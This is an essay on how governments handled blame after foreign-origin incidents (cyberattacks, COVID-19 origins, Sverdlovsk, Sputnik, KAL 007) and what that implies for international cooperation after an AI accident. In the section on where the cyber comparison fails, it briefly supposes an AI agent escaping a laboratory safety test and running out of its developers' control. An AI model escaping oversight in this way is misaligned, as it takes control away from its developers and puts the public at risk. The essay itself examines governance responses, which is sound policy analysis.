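In a report in the spring of 2018, the US Trade Representative's office said that China had broken its 2015 agreement on espionage. Mitchell (2018), in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, noted that the report helped to justify new tariffs on Chinese goods. In a Reuters story carried by the South China Morning Post that November, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, also said that China was violating the agreement, but added that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since it was made.

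Segal and Laskai suggest that worsening relations may have caused the hacking to resume. As tariffs rose and American officials blocked Chinese investment, Beijing had less to gain by keeping its word. This would be a security dilemma that developed slowly. Their other explanation is that China had never meant to stop. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the later hacking which was right.

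American policy after 2018 seems to fit the thesis much better. US Cyber Command adopted a strategy of disrupting foreign hacking "at its source", meaning inside networks abroad. The Commerce Department also barred exports of American technology to the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua after accusations that it had recruited people to steal secrets from the American company Micron. An American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua of the theft in 2024, more than five years after the export ban.

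### Colonial Pipeline and the criminals next door

On 7 May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, whose main pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution and reopened it five days later, but by then drivers had emptied thousands of filling stations. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, part of which the Justice Department recovered.

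The FBI named DarkSide within three days. Biden said that the criminals appeared to live in Russia and that there was no evidence the Russian government was involved, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with them. The security scholar Jason Healey devised a scale of ten degrees of state responsibility, which Egloff and Smeets reproduce. It runs from attacks that a government forbids and helps to stop, through attacks it knows about and ignores, to attacks by its own forces. Biden's statement placed Russia somewhere in the middle of this scale and invited it to move toward stopping such attacks.

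At the summit in Geneva on 16 June, Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he said should be off limits, and the two agreed that their experts would hold talks. Biden had proposed the summit before the attack, so blaming criminals had not made it possible, but it did give the Americans a practical request. They could ask Putin to arrest a gang, which he could do without confessing to anything, whereas he was never going to arrest the intelligence officers behind SolarWinds.

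In July 2021 the Russian-speaking group REvil attacked up to 1,500 businesses through software made by Kaseya. President Biden called President Putin and said he expected Russia to act against such groups even when the state had not sponsored them. In September a senior FBI official said he had seen no sign of a Russian crackdown. That autumn the United States and its partners reportedly broke into REvil's servers, and US prosecutors charged two suspected members.

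On 14 January 2022, eight months after the Colonial Pipeline attack, Russia's security service announced raids on 14 suspected members of REvil and said it had acted at America's request. An American official said one of those arrested was behind the pipeline attack. Russian troops were massing near Ukraine at the time, and hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites on the day of the announcement. Some observers thought the Kremlin was using the arrests to show Washington what cooperation it could lose by opposing an invasion.

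Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. By April a Russian official was saying that the United States had closed the channel for talks on cybersecurity. Russian courts convicted eight of the arrested men, largely over stolen payment card data rather than attacks on American companies. Four were released in 2025 because they had already served their sentences in custody.

A careful accusation made cooperation possible, but a much larger conflict ended that possibility within weeks. The arrests show that hostile governments could still cooperate after an attack from one country's territory had emptied filling stations in the other, though they don't prove that blaming private actors leads to cooperation.

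The attack also changed rules inside the United States. Before May 2021, pipeline companies followed federal cybersecurity guidelines voluntarily. Within three weeks of the attack, the Transportation Security Administration ordered them to report attacks and name a person responsible for security, and it later required specific defences. Biden also signed an order on 12 May to improve federal cybersecurity. Officials had begun drafting it after SolarWinds, which they blamed on Russian spies while also treating weak American software as a problem.

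### Chinese hackers inside American networks

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese hacking group that the company and Western governments exposed in May 2023. American agencies said in February 2024 that the group had kept access to some infrastructure companies for at least five years, apparently to disrupt them in a crisis rather than to spy on them. The FBI obtained court permission to remove the group's malware from hundreds of routers that the hackers used to hide their traffic.

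China denied responsibility, and one of its cybersecurity agencies claimed that the Americans had invented the story. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials, at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The American delegation took this as both an admission and a warning. In April 2025, police in Harbin publicly accused three people of hacking the Asian Winter Games for the NSA.

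Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. It collected call records and in some cases listened to conversations, including those of people involved in the 2024 presidential campaigns. In January 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a company in Sichuan over the intrusions. That August, agencies from 13 countries jointly named three Chinese companies that they said had helped such hackers.

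The US government then became more cautious, although the thesis would predict harsher measures. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the government had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security to protect a trade truce. The US still blamed China as firmly as before, but punishing it had become riskier for the US economy because China had recently shown that it could restrict supplies of rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

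Safety rules did not replace the sanctions. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that telecommunications companies were legally required to secure their networks against intruders. In November, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling and said companies were improving security voluntarily. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that Salt Typhoon had got into email systems used by staff of congressional committees.

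### What the two bargains had in common

Governments that blamed a cyberattack on a rival government or its agents usually imposed some penalty, and sometimes also reached a narrow bargain with the rival. The penalties were mostly criminal charges against people who would never stand trial and sanctions on people with little money in the United States. The governments did not agree to general limits on hacking tools in any of the eight cases.

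The two bargains, with China in 2015 and Russia in 2021–22, had features that would help after an AI incident. Each concerned a specific kind of conduct, and the accused government could change its behaviour without admitting guilt. Both governments also wanted something from Washington at the time, China a smooth state visit and Russia a hearing on wider security disputes. The United States had a threat in reserve in both cases, which suggests that pressure and negotiation can work together.

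But both bargains depended heavily on the wider relationship. The one with China weakened as the trade dispute grew, and the one with Russia collapsed when Russia invaded Ukraine. An AI agreement would last longer if it had its own inspectors and channels, and if both governments valued it enough to keep it while they quarreled about something else.

### Could outsiders settle who did it?

If governments accuse selectively and for political reasons, an independent body might be more believable. In 2017, Davis and colleagues at RAND, funded by Microsoft, proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Its 20 to 40 members would come from technology companies, universities and research organisations in many countries. They suggested including both Microsoft and China's Huawei. Governments could offer evidence but not join.

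A victim would ask the consortium to investigate and give a small team, often fewer than ten people, access to its own systems. The other members would challenge the team's findings. The consortium would then publish its evidence, a level of confidence and any dissenting opinions, and leave punishment to others. It could choose its cases, perhaps letting a minority of members accept one, as four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can.

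Davis and colleagues excluded governments from their proposed attribution body because states often refuse to publish their evidence, have political reasons to shape the findings, and might steer investigators away from their own operations. The Internet Governance Project's *A Global Cyber-Attribution Organization* (2017) also opposed a body run by governments. Microsoft's original proposal and an earlier one from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had included governments.

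But governments often have the best evidence. After the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack, several security experts doubted the published evidence, which relied partly on similarities in code and on internet addresses. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which helped explain why officials were confident. US officials would have been very unlikely to share that intelligence with a committee that included Chinese companies.

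Davis and colleagues accept that the consortium would sometimes have to say it could not reach a finding without government intelligence. They argue that private investigators have solved important cases without it, as Mandiant did in 2013. They also point to international inquiries into the sinking of a South Korean warship in 2010 and the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014. North Korea and Russia rejected the findings, but the published technical evidence persuaded most others, which is probably the best result an independent body could hope for.

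The law professor Kristen Eichensehr doubts the value of a central institution for attributing attacks, which would take a long time to set up. She notes that companies and research groups already name attackers, often faster and in more detail than governments do, and sometimes when governments prefer to say nothing. Having many investigators also makes it harder for one captured or mistaken body to decide who is blamed, but it lets a government pick whichever finding suits it.

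Outside investigators may be more useful after an agreement than before one. A post on Lawfare argues that FireEye's evidence of falling Chinese intrusions may have helped sustain the 2015 agreement by keeping a few ambiguous incidents from dominating American politics. An AI agreement would face the same danger, since one alarming report could persuade either side that the other was cheating.

The consortium would need a different design to investigate AI accidents. Its planned investigations start with the computers of a victim who agrees to have them examined. After an AI accident, however, the developer's logs matter more, and only the developer's own government could easily force the developer to share them.

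### Where the comparison with AI accidents fails

Hackers break in deliberately, even when they do not foresee the consequences. Of these cases, NotPetya is the closest to an accident, because the malware spread far beyond Ukraine and hit companies in Russia. Western governments still treated it as a reckless hostile act, which was reasonable because Russian officers had released a weapon on purpose. Their response does not show how they would treat a Chinese laboratory whose AI agent escaped from a safety test.

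States also know roughly what to expect from espionage, because they spy on each other, complain when they catch someone, and mostly carry on. That helps explain why the theft of 21.5 million personnel records brought no formal accusation. A runaway AI agent could cause more alarm even if it did less damage, because neither government would know whether the other had it under control.

A government that stays silent about a foreign spy may learn more by watching, but if it stays silent about an AI flaw, laboratories elsewhere may build the same flaw into their own systems. Naming a country could also mislead engineers into concluding that only Chinese or only American agents behave that way. Neuberger wanted network managers to hear that a foreign service was exploiting a flaw so that they would fix it, but a developer with a similar AI system needs to know how the failure happened more than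 which laboratory it came from.

Cyberattacks and AI incidents differ most in their remedies. A government accused of a cyberattack can order its hackers to stop, as China may have done in 2015, or arrest criminals, as Russia did in 2022. An order can't fix an unknown fault in an AI system, though the government can suspend the system while engineers look for the cause.

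## What the dispute over COVID-19's origins did to cooperation

The COVID-19 pandemic comes closer than any cyberattack to showing how a government treats a rival's accident. American intelligence agencies disagree about whether the virus reached people from an animal or through a mistake by researchers, but in 2021 they agreed that nobody had developed it as a weapon. Washington therefore suspected a rival of negligence, which is the hardest case to predict.

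### Two hypotheses and the missing records

The first known cases appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019. The natural-spillover hypothesis is that people caught the virus from an animal, perhaps one on sale at the city's Huanan market. The research-accident hypothesis is that somebody caught it while collecting samples or working in a laboratory. Suspicion falls mostly on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. Such an accident would not require an engineered virus, since a scientist can catch a natural one.

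In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked 27 scientists to examine the virus's origins independently. They reported in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) that the available evidence best supports an animal origin, but they could not say when, where or how the first person caught the virus. Its closest known relatives, from bats in China and Laos, are too different to be its direct source. The market played a significant part in the early spread, but infected people or animals may have brought the virus there from elsewhere. Nobody has thoroughly traced the farms and traders that supplied the market.

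The group could neither confirm nor exclude a laboratory accident. WHO had asked China for staff health records, safety documents and audits from the Wuhan laboratories, and China refused. WHO also asked the United States and Germany for the data behind their assessments of the virus's origin. The United States did not share its data, and Germany replied that its work was unfinished. But the Chinese records matter most, because only they could show what the laboratories were doing in 2019.

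Even an independent group of scientists split partly along national lines. The members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked WHO to leave their names off the report, and a fourth member did the same and resigned two weeks before publication. A Cuban scientist signed but objected to considering a laboratory accident at all. Critics complained that the report added little new information, and Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) put much of the blame on data that China withheld.

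The American agencies are divided too. The table gives the last position and the last level of confidence that became public for each.

| Body | Leaning | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Laboratory | Low (January 2025) |
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate (2021) |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low (2023) |
| Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Natural | Low (2021) |

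In American intelligence, "low confidence" means the information is thin, fragmentary or of doubtful reliability. "Moderate" means it is credible and plausible but not corroborated enough. Some of these levels may be out of date. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes the agencies' positions in January 2025, using a memo the advocacy group obtained through a lawsuit. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements, but officials blacked out which ones. Officials also wrote that both hypotheses remained plausible and that they planned a panel of outside experts. News reports at the time said the CIA's move towards a laboratory origin was not due to new intelligence.

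Political appointees have been much more certain than the analysts. In June 2026 a press release from the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, described the Wuhan research as "widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak" (ODNI, *Press Releases 2026*). The documents she released included a 2020 assessment from Livermore, a US government laboratory. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, Livermore's analysts had argued only that the Wuhan institute had the ability and the research programme needed for such a leak.

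### From praise to accusation

The two governments did not blame each other at first. On 24 January 2020 President Trump publicly thanked President Xi and praised China's transparency. By March the disease was spreading in the United States. On 12 March Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. A few days later Trump started calling it the "Chinese Virus", and he defended the phrase as a reply to the claim about American soldiers.

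Diplomats soon found it harder to agree on wording. Foreign ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, failed to issue a joint statement on 25 March because the United States wanted to call the virus the "Wuhan virus". Two days earlier, the UN secretary-general had called for a worldwide ceasefire during the pandemic. The Security Council did not support his call until 1 July, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention WHO.

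On 30 April Trump said he had seen evidence that gave him high confidence in a laboratory origin. That same day his own intelligence office said it was still examining the question. He made the accusation before the agencies had reached a finding, and they still have not agreed on one.

### What happened to Australia

On 19 April 2020 Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent international inquiry into the outbreak. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, then suggested giving health investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. Neither had accused China of releasing the virus, but the Chinese ambassador told an Australian newspaper that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine. In May China suspended imports from four Australian meat plants and put duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. Over the next year it also restricted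 imports of Australian wine, coal, lobster and other goods.

Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 only partly explains China's restrictions on Australian trade, although they are often described as punishment for it. In November 2020 Chinese officials gave Australian journalists a list of 14 complaints that included the call for an inquiry. The list also included Australia's 2018 decision to ban the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network, and China had opened its investigation into Australian barley that same year. It is hard to know how many of the restrictions China would have imposed without Australia's call.

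The quarrel also ended without any answer about where the virus came from. Relations improved after Australians elected a new government in May 2022, and China lifted its duties on barley in August 2023 and on wine in March 2024.

China did accept a differently worded inquiry. On 19 May 2020, a day after it announced the barley duties, it joined a consensus at the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, on a resolution drafted by the European Union. The resolution asked for an impartial review of the international response and for work to identify the animal source of the virus. It did not mention a laboratory, which made the inquiry acceptable to China but left one of the two hypotheses outside the investigators' instructions from the start.

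### The mission to Wuhan

WHO negotiated the terms of the study with China, and 17 international and 17 Chinese experts worked on it together. The international team was in Wuhan from mid-January to 10 February 2021. The joint report, published in March, rated infection through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The team had not inspected the laboratories' safety arrangements. Representatives of the Wuhan institute had told the team that staff followed the proper procedures.

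WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had not examined the possibility of a laboratory accident extensively enough. Fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, complained about delays and missing data. The mission's leader, Peter Ben Embarek, later told Danish television that his Chinese colleagues had agreed to mention the laboratory hypothesis only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. When WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of the Wuhan laboratories, a Chinese health minister rejected it in July 2021 as arrogant towards science.

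WHO then turned to the independent advisory group. The first team got into Wuhan because China helped run the study, but China's role also led many governments to disbelieve the team's verdict on the laboratory. The advisory group was free to consider any hypothesis but never saw the records. Anyone who designs an inquiry into an AI incident in a rival's laboratory will probably also struggle to get both access to the evidence and findings that other governments believe.

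### Leaving WHO twice

In April 2020 President Trump suspended American payments to WHO. In May he said that China controlled the organisation and that the United States would end its relationship with WHO. In July he gave formal notice of withdrawal, due to take effect a year later, but President Biden cancelled it on his first day in office in January 2021.

Trump began a second withdrawal from WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His order cited WHO's handling of the pandemic, its lack of independence from its members and the size of American payments, which he compared with China's much smaller ones. It didn't mention a laboratory. The order took the United States out of negotiations on a pandemic treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

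The United States left WHO even though WHO has repeatedly asked China for the records it withholds. The United States can no longer use its membership to push for a tougher inquiry. China meanwhile gained some influence, and in May 2025 it promised WHO an extra $500 million over five years.

### Two official accounts in April 2025

On 18 April 2025 the US government replaced its public information sites about COVID-19 with the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), a web page that presents a laboratory accident as the true origin. Ten days later China's State Council, its cabinet, published a white paper on the virus's origins. According to WHO's advisory group, the Chinese government concluded that origins research in China was complete and that the virus had entered the country on frozen goods from abroad. The group disagreed that the research was complete and found no new evidence for the frozen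 goods claim. China also proposed investigating laboratories in other countries, and the white paper pointed to the United States as a place where the virus might have emerged earlier.

This was partly accusation and reply, but both governments also had reasons to discredit each other that had nothing to do with the virus. That same month, the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China raised its own to 125 per cent.

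Much of the White House page was about Americans. It criticised lockdowns, masks and Anthony Fauci, who had led the government's infectious disease institute when it funded research in Wuhan through an American group. IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* notes that Fauci has denied funding gain-of-function research there, as federal rules defined it, and that Democratic and Republican investigators disagreed about his account. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more infectious or harmful. AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Fauci declined to answer dozens of questions from a Senate committee, citing his constitutional right against self-incrimination. Blaming a foreign laboratory gave Americans another reason to accuse each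 other instead of uniting them against a rival.

### Each explanation brought its own remedy

The clearest support for the thesis is how governments responded to the source they believed in, or at least wanted others to believe in. In February 2020, when Chinese officials thought the market was the likely source, China banned the trade in most wild land animals for food. When they began to suspect that the danger came from abroad, in frozen imports, they tested and disinfected foreign food at ports and warehouses, and continued until January 2023.

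The American remedy for a laboratory accident was an executive order that Trump signed on 5 May 2025. It told federal agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", with China as the example, and in other countries without adequate oversight.

There is a decent case for the order even if one blames nobody. In May 2024 Biden's health department suspended funding for EcoHealth Alliance, which had passed American money to Wuhan, because the group had failed to monitor the work properly. A government that can't supervise risky research abroad has good reason not to pay for it. But the order doesn't affect research that China pays for itself, which is now the most likely source of a future accident in Wuhan.

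A common laboratory-safety standard would at least address that research. WHO's advisory group cited, as an example, recent work at the Wuhan institute on a newly found bat coronavirus that can enter cells through the same human receptor as the COVID-19 virus. The scientists used a laboratory at the second of four safety levels, with some extra precautions. The group advised countries to consider putting such viruses in a higher risk category and to decide on precautions by following WHO's laboratory biosafety manual. The manual applies equally to every country, but it is only guidance, and Australia, Canada, the United States and the European Union each have their own guidance.

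Rivals have accepted stricter controls on smallpox. Only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia, are authorised to keep the virus, and WHO inspects both. Extending this arrangement to coronaviruses would be much harder, because hundreds of laboratories study them and researchers keep finding new ones in bats. But the arrangement shows that the United States and Russia can let outsiders check their most sensitive biological work, provided that both face the same inspection.

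Besides cutting off foreign laboratories, Trump's order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States until the government had written new rules. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The belief that a Chinese laboratory had caused the pandemic thus led the American government to restrain its own scientists, whereas the thesis predicts that it would urge them to get ahead.

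The United States had taken a similar step earlier, when no foreign country was to blame. In October 2014 it paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, after staff at federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It lifted the pause in 2017. The United States responded with domestic limits both to accidents at home and to a suspected accident abroad, and did not seek a binding agreement with China in either case.

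There is little reason to expect the same of AI. Few people think that a country gains a decisive advantage by making viruses more infectious in a university laboratory, so the United States loses little by stopping, even if China continues (in the assurance game, s is small). But many American officials think the United States would lose a great deal by falling behind China in AI.

### What went ahead anyway

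On 11 January 2020 a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai published the genome of the virus through an Australian colleague, and companies in the United States and Germany began to design vaccines from it within days. The German company BioNTech soon partnered with Fosun, a Chinese company, and Pfizer, an American one. Scientists around the world shared millions of viral genomes while their governments traded accusations. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, counts this scientific work as a relative success.

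Those governments still agreed to change the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country and set out what a government must do when a dangerous outbreak begins. The Biden administration proposed amendments in January 2022, although the year before it had complained about the Wuhan mission and ordered its intelligence agencies to look again at a laboratory origin. WHO's members adopted amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. Among other things, these created a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency. The Trump administration rejected them in July 2025, and they took effect for most other countries that September.

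WHO's members had also agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as the first legally binding instrument of its kind. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed and 11 abstained. China voted in favour, and the United States was absent. The agreement's article on prevention covers both laboratory safety and diseases that spread from animals, so countries could agree to reduce both dangers without deciding which had caused the pandemic.

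The Pandemic Agreement is not in force, though. Countries cannot sign it until they have finished an annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 must then ratify it. Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating drug companies would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

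Negotiators missed the first deadline for the annex, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly gave them another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). Both the African countries and the European Union have proposed legally binding contracts and a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO. They disagree about who should hold the samples and data, on what terms others may use them, and when a company's duty to share begins.

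*Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that developing countries pressed for binding contracts with drug companies at the September round. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes that round as calm, with some convergence but no consensus. On 13 November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target. The remaining argument is between countries that expect to supply pathogens and countries that expect to sell medicines, so settling where COVID-19 came from would do very little to end it.

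### How much of the damage came from blame

Some of the failures people attribute to the origins dispute have other causes, including poor countries' wait for vaccines. In September 2020 the Trump administration declined to join COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, and a spokesman said the United States would not let organisations influenced by WHO and China constrain it. Blame can explain that refusal, but it doesn't explain the wait. Britain and Canada joined COVAX and still ordered enough doses to vaccinate their own populations more than twice over. Rich countries put their own voters first whether or not they were angry with China.

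Elections explain a lot of American policy toward WHO. The United States announced its withdrawal under Trump, stayed under Biden and left after Trump returned to office. The evidence about the virus's origin changed much less. US intelligence agencies were divided in both 2021 and January 2025, mostly with low confidence, and Biden's officials knew about the case for a laboratory accident when they proposed the new health regulations. Suspicion of China was compatible with working through WHO, but the presidents differed in how they wanted to deal with international organisations.

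The tariff war between the United States and China began in 2018, before the pandemic. The two countries signed a partial truce in January 2020, and Trump kept it for the rest of the year while blaming China for the virus almost daily.

China's secrecy also began before anyone in Washington had accused it of anything. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease, and health officials told laboratories to hand over or destroy their samples, an order they later explained as a safety measure. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the day after he published the genome. Accusations may well have made China less willing to open its records later, but they can't have caused the secrecy of the first few weeks, when the best evidence was still available.

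Germany's government seems to have believed that a laboratory accident was likely without publicly accusing China. In March 2025 two German newspapers reported that the country's foreign intelligence service had in 2020 put the probability of such an accident at 80 to 95 per cent. Successive governments kept the assessment secret, and Germany remained one of WHO's largest funders and supported the Pandemic Agreement. If the reports are right, a government can think that a rival's laboratory probably caused a disaster and still choose to negotiate with that rival about preventing the next one. The comparison is limited because Germany was not competing with China to lead the world and sold many cars there.

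Blame is the best explanation for the few remaining effects. It delayed or prevented joint statements in 2020, added to China's reasons for punishing Australia, and probably helped persuade China to refuse the second phase of the inquiry. It also gave American politicians who already disliked WHO a popular reason to leave it. These effects were harmful, but they did not ruin global health cooperation.

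### Would an earlier inquiry have helped?

An investigation in the first weeks could have answered questions that may now be impossible to answer. Officials closed the Huanan market on 1 January 2020. They took swabs from its stalls, but nobody is known to have tested the live wild mammals, such as raccoon dogs, that traders had sold there. Investigators could have tested those animals, the farms they came from, and the blood of traders and laboratory staff. They could also have copied the laboratories' inventories before anyone had a reason to alter them.

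WHO could not do any of this without China's permission, and China had reasons to refuse whichever hypothesis was true. Tracing the virus to the market would have embarrassed officials who had failed to regulate the wildlife trade after the SARS outbreak of 2002–04, and tracing it to a laboratory would have been worse. Either finding would also have shown how local officials handled the first warnings. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a laboratory accident than many Americans suppose.

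If the inquiry had happened anyway and found an infected raccoon dog, the American accusation about the laboratory would probably have faded, though Trump could still have complained about the delay in warning the world, which was most of his case against WHO. If it had found an infected researcher instead, demands for compensation would have been stronger, but so would demands for inspections of laboratories everywhere, and China could hardly have dismissed the danger as an American invention. In either case, governments would at least have known which hazard to reduce first.

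After Chernobyl, physical evidence pointed to a Soviet reactor within days, and there was already an international agency that both blocs trusted. The mission to Wuhan, by contrast, arrived more than a year after the first cases, on terms that WHO had to negotiate with the government under suspicion. An AI inquiry could start sooner if governments agreed in advance to require developers to preserve their logs as soon as they learn of a serious incident and to deposit a sealed copy with a body that both sides accept. The animals at the Huanan market were gone before anyone abroad knew to ask for them, but logs can be copied automatically within hours.

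## Cold War shocks that came from the Soviet Union

Between 1957 and 1986, the Soviet Union gave the United States four famous shocks, and American governments responded to them differently. They raced after a satellite launch, spent a decade making accusations after an anthrax outbreak, and signed agreements within a year of both the shooting down of an airliner and a nuclear accident. Because the culprit was the same each time, these differences suggest that foreign origin alone is not enough to cause racing and punishment.

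### Sputnik and the money that followed

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The satellite did no harm, and Soviet radio announced the launch within hours. Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett, who ran the US Navy's research office, dismissed Sputnik as a lump of iron that almost anyone could have launched. But the rocket that carried it could also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. The Soviet government had announced a test of that rocket in August, but few Americans paid much attention.

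Congress and President Eisenhower responded with money and new institutions. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the agency now called DARPA to fund advanced research, and in July Congress passed the law creating NASA. An education act in September provided about $1 billion over four years, much of it for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, rose from about $40 million before Sputnik to more than $130 million in 1959.

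The United States raced after Sputnik without blaming the Soviet Union, because the launch had broken no rule. Americans were alarmed by evidence that a rival they had thought backward was ahead, and commentators compare strong Chinese AI releases to Sputnik for the same reason. Part of the alarm was mistaken. John F. Kennedy and other politicians warned of a "missile gap", but in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, fewer than the Americans had.

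Some officials saw an advantage in the launch. Four days afterward, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Soviets might have done the United States a good turn by establishing that satellites could pass over other countries, because the Americans were planning spy satellites.

During the race, the two rivals still showed restraint with another technology. In late 1958, about a year after Sputnik, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear tests while they negotiated a ban, and the suspension lasted until 1961. They stopped testing largely because people feared radioactive fallout, especially after an American test in the Pacific in 1954 had contaminated islanders and Japanese fishermen.

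### An anthrax leak at a secret plant

In April 1979 maintenance staff at a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, failed to replace a filter in a vent. Anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhood downwind, and at least 68 people died. The leak was an accident, but the plant was producing anthrax for weapons, which the Soviet Union had promised not to do when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

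*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American officials came to suspect that the deaths were connected with weapons. In October 1979, a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany carried a brief report of the outbreak, but the CIA thought it had too little evidence to make that connection. After more detailed reports early in 1980, analysts looked again at satellite images from the previous spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site.

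The American ambassador raised the matter in Moscow on 17 March 1980, and the press reported the story within a day. A State Department spokesman spoke of "disturbing indications" that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, according to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?*, but he conceded that the release might have been accidental. On 20 March the Soviet foreign ministry replied that people had eaten infected meat. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State* (1980) records that the ministry also complained that someone wanted to discredit the treaty just as its members were reviewing it in Geneva.

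The Americans were right about the leak but disagreed about how much it proved. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* found a high probability that the site still had an active weapons programme. The department itself, which had to deliver the accusation, dissented. It accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

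The dispute soon affected other arms control efforts. In the autumn of 1980, Secretary of State Muskie gave the Soviet ambassador a note about SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The note warned that the unanswered questions about Sverdlovsk could affect the treaty's approval and later negotiations (*Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*).

Under President Reagan, officials also accused Soviet allies of using a fungal poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. Investigators later found no good evidence for this. Wampler and Blanton suggest that the lack of evidence probably made Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, more doubtful about the anthrax charge as well. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk, although the anthrax charge was true.

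In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, told President Bush that the anthrax had come from a weapons site. Yeltsin had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. Meselson's team then visited the city, with the kind of access that China has refused over COVID-19, and found that nearly all the victims had been inside a narrow plume downwind of the site. Meselson published this in 1994, fifteen years after the leak, and in 1998 a Russian general was still denying it.

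The accusation did not lead the United States to resume making biological weapons, which President Nixon had given up in 1969, though Reagan's government spent more on defences against them. The Soviet government moved its production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where a plant could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Nobody had the right to inspect the plant, because the treaty has no inspectors.

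Some cooperation on the treaty also continued despite the quarrel. In September 1986 its members agreed by consensus on measures to reduce doubts and suspicions about biological work, according to *Second Treaty Review Conference calls for measures to strengthen biological weapons ban*. For example, they would exchange data on high-security laboratories and report unusual outbreaks. At the same conference a Soviet expert repeated the official account of the outbreak. The Soviet government could safely agree to these measures because they were too weak to expose it, so its consent is poor evidence of trust.

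### An airliner mistaken for a spy plane

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. The crew had left Alaska with the autopilot in the wrong mode and had drifted far into Soviet airspace. Soviet radar operators had been tracking an American reconnaissance plane in the area earlier that night, and their commanders seem to have mistaken the airliner for it. The attack was deliberate but probably based on a mistake. The Soviet pilot later said he had recognised a civilian type of aircraft but thought it might be spying.

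The Soviet government at first said the plane had flown on towards the Sea of Japan, and admitted only on 6 September that its fighter had stopped the flight. Soviet divers secretly recovered the flight recorders that autumn, but the rest of the world did not learn of this until 1992.

On 5 September Reagan called the attack a massacre and said that no pilot could have mistaken the plane for anything but an airliner. A month later, when most people had already heard his version, the New York Times reported that American intelligence experts thought the Soviets had not known the plane was civilian.

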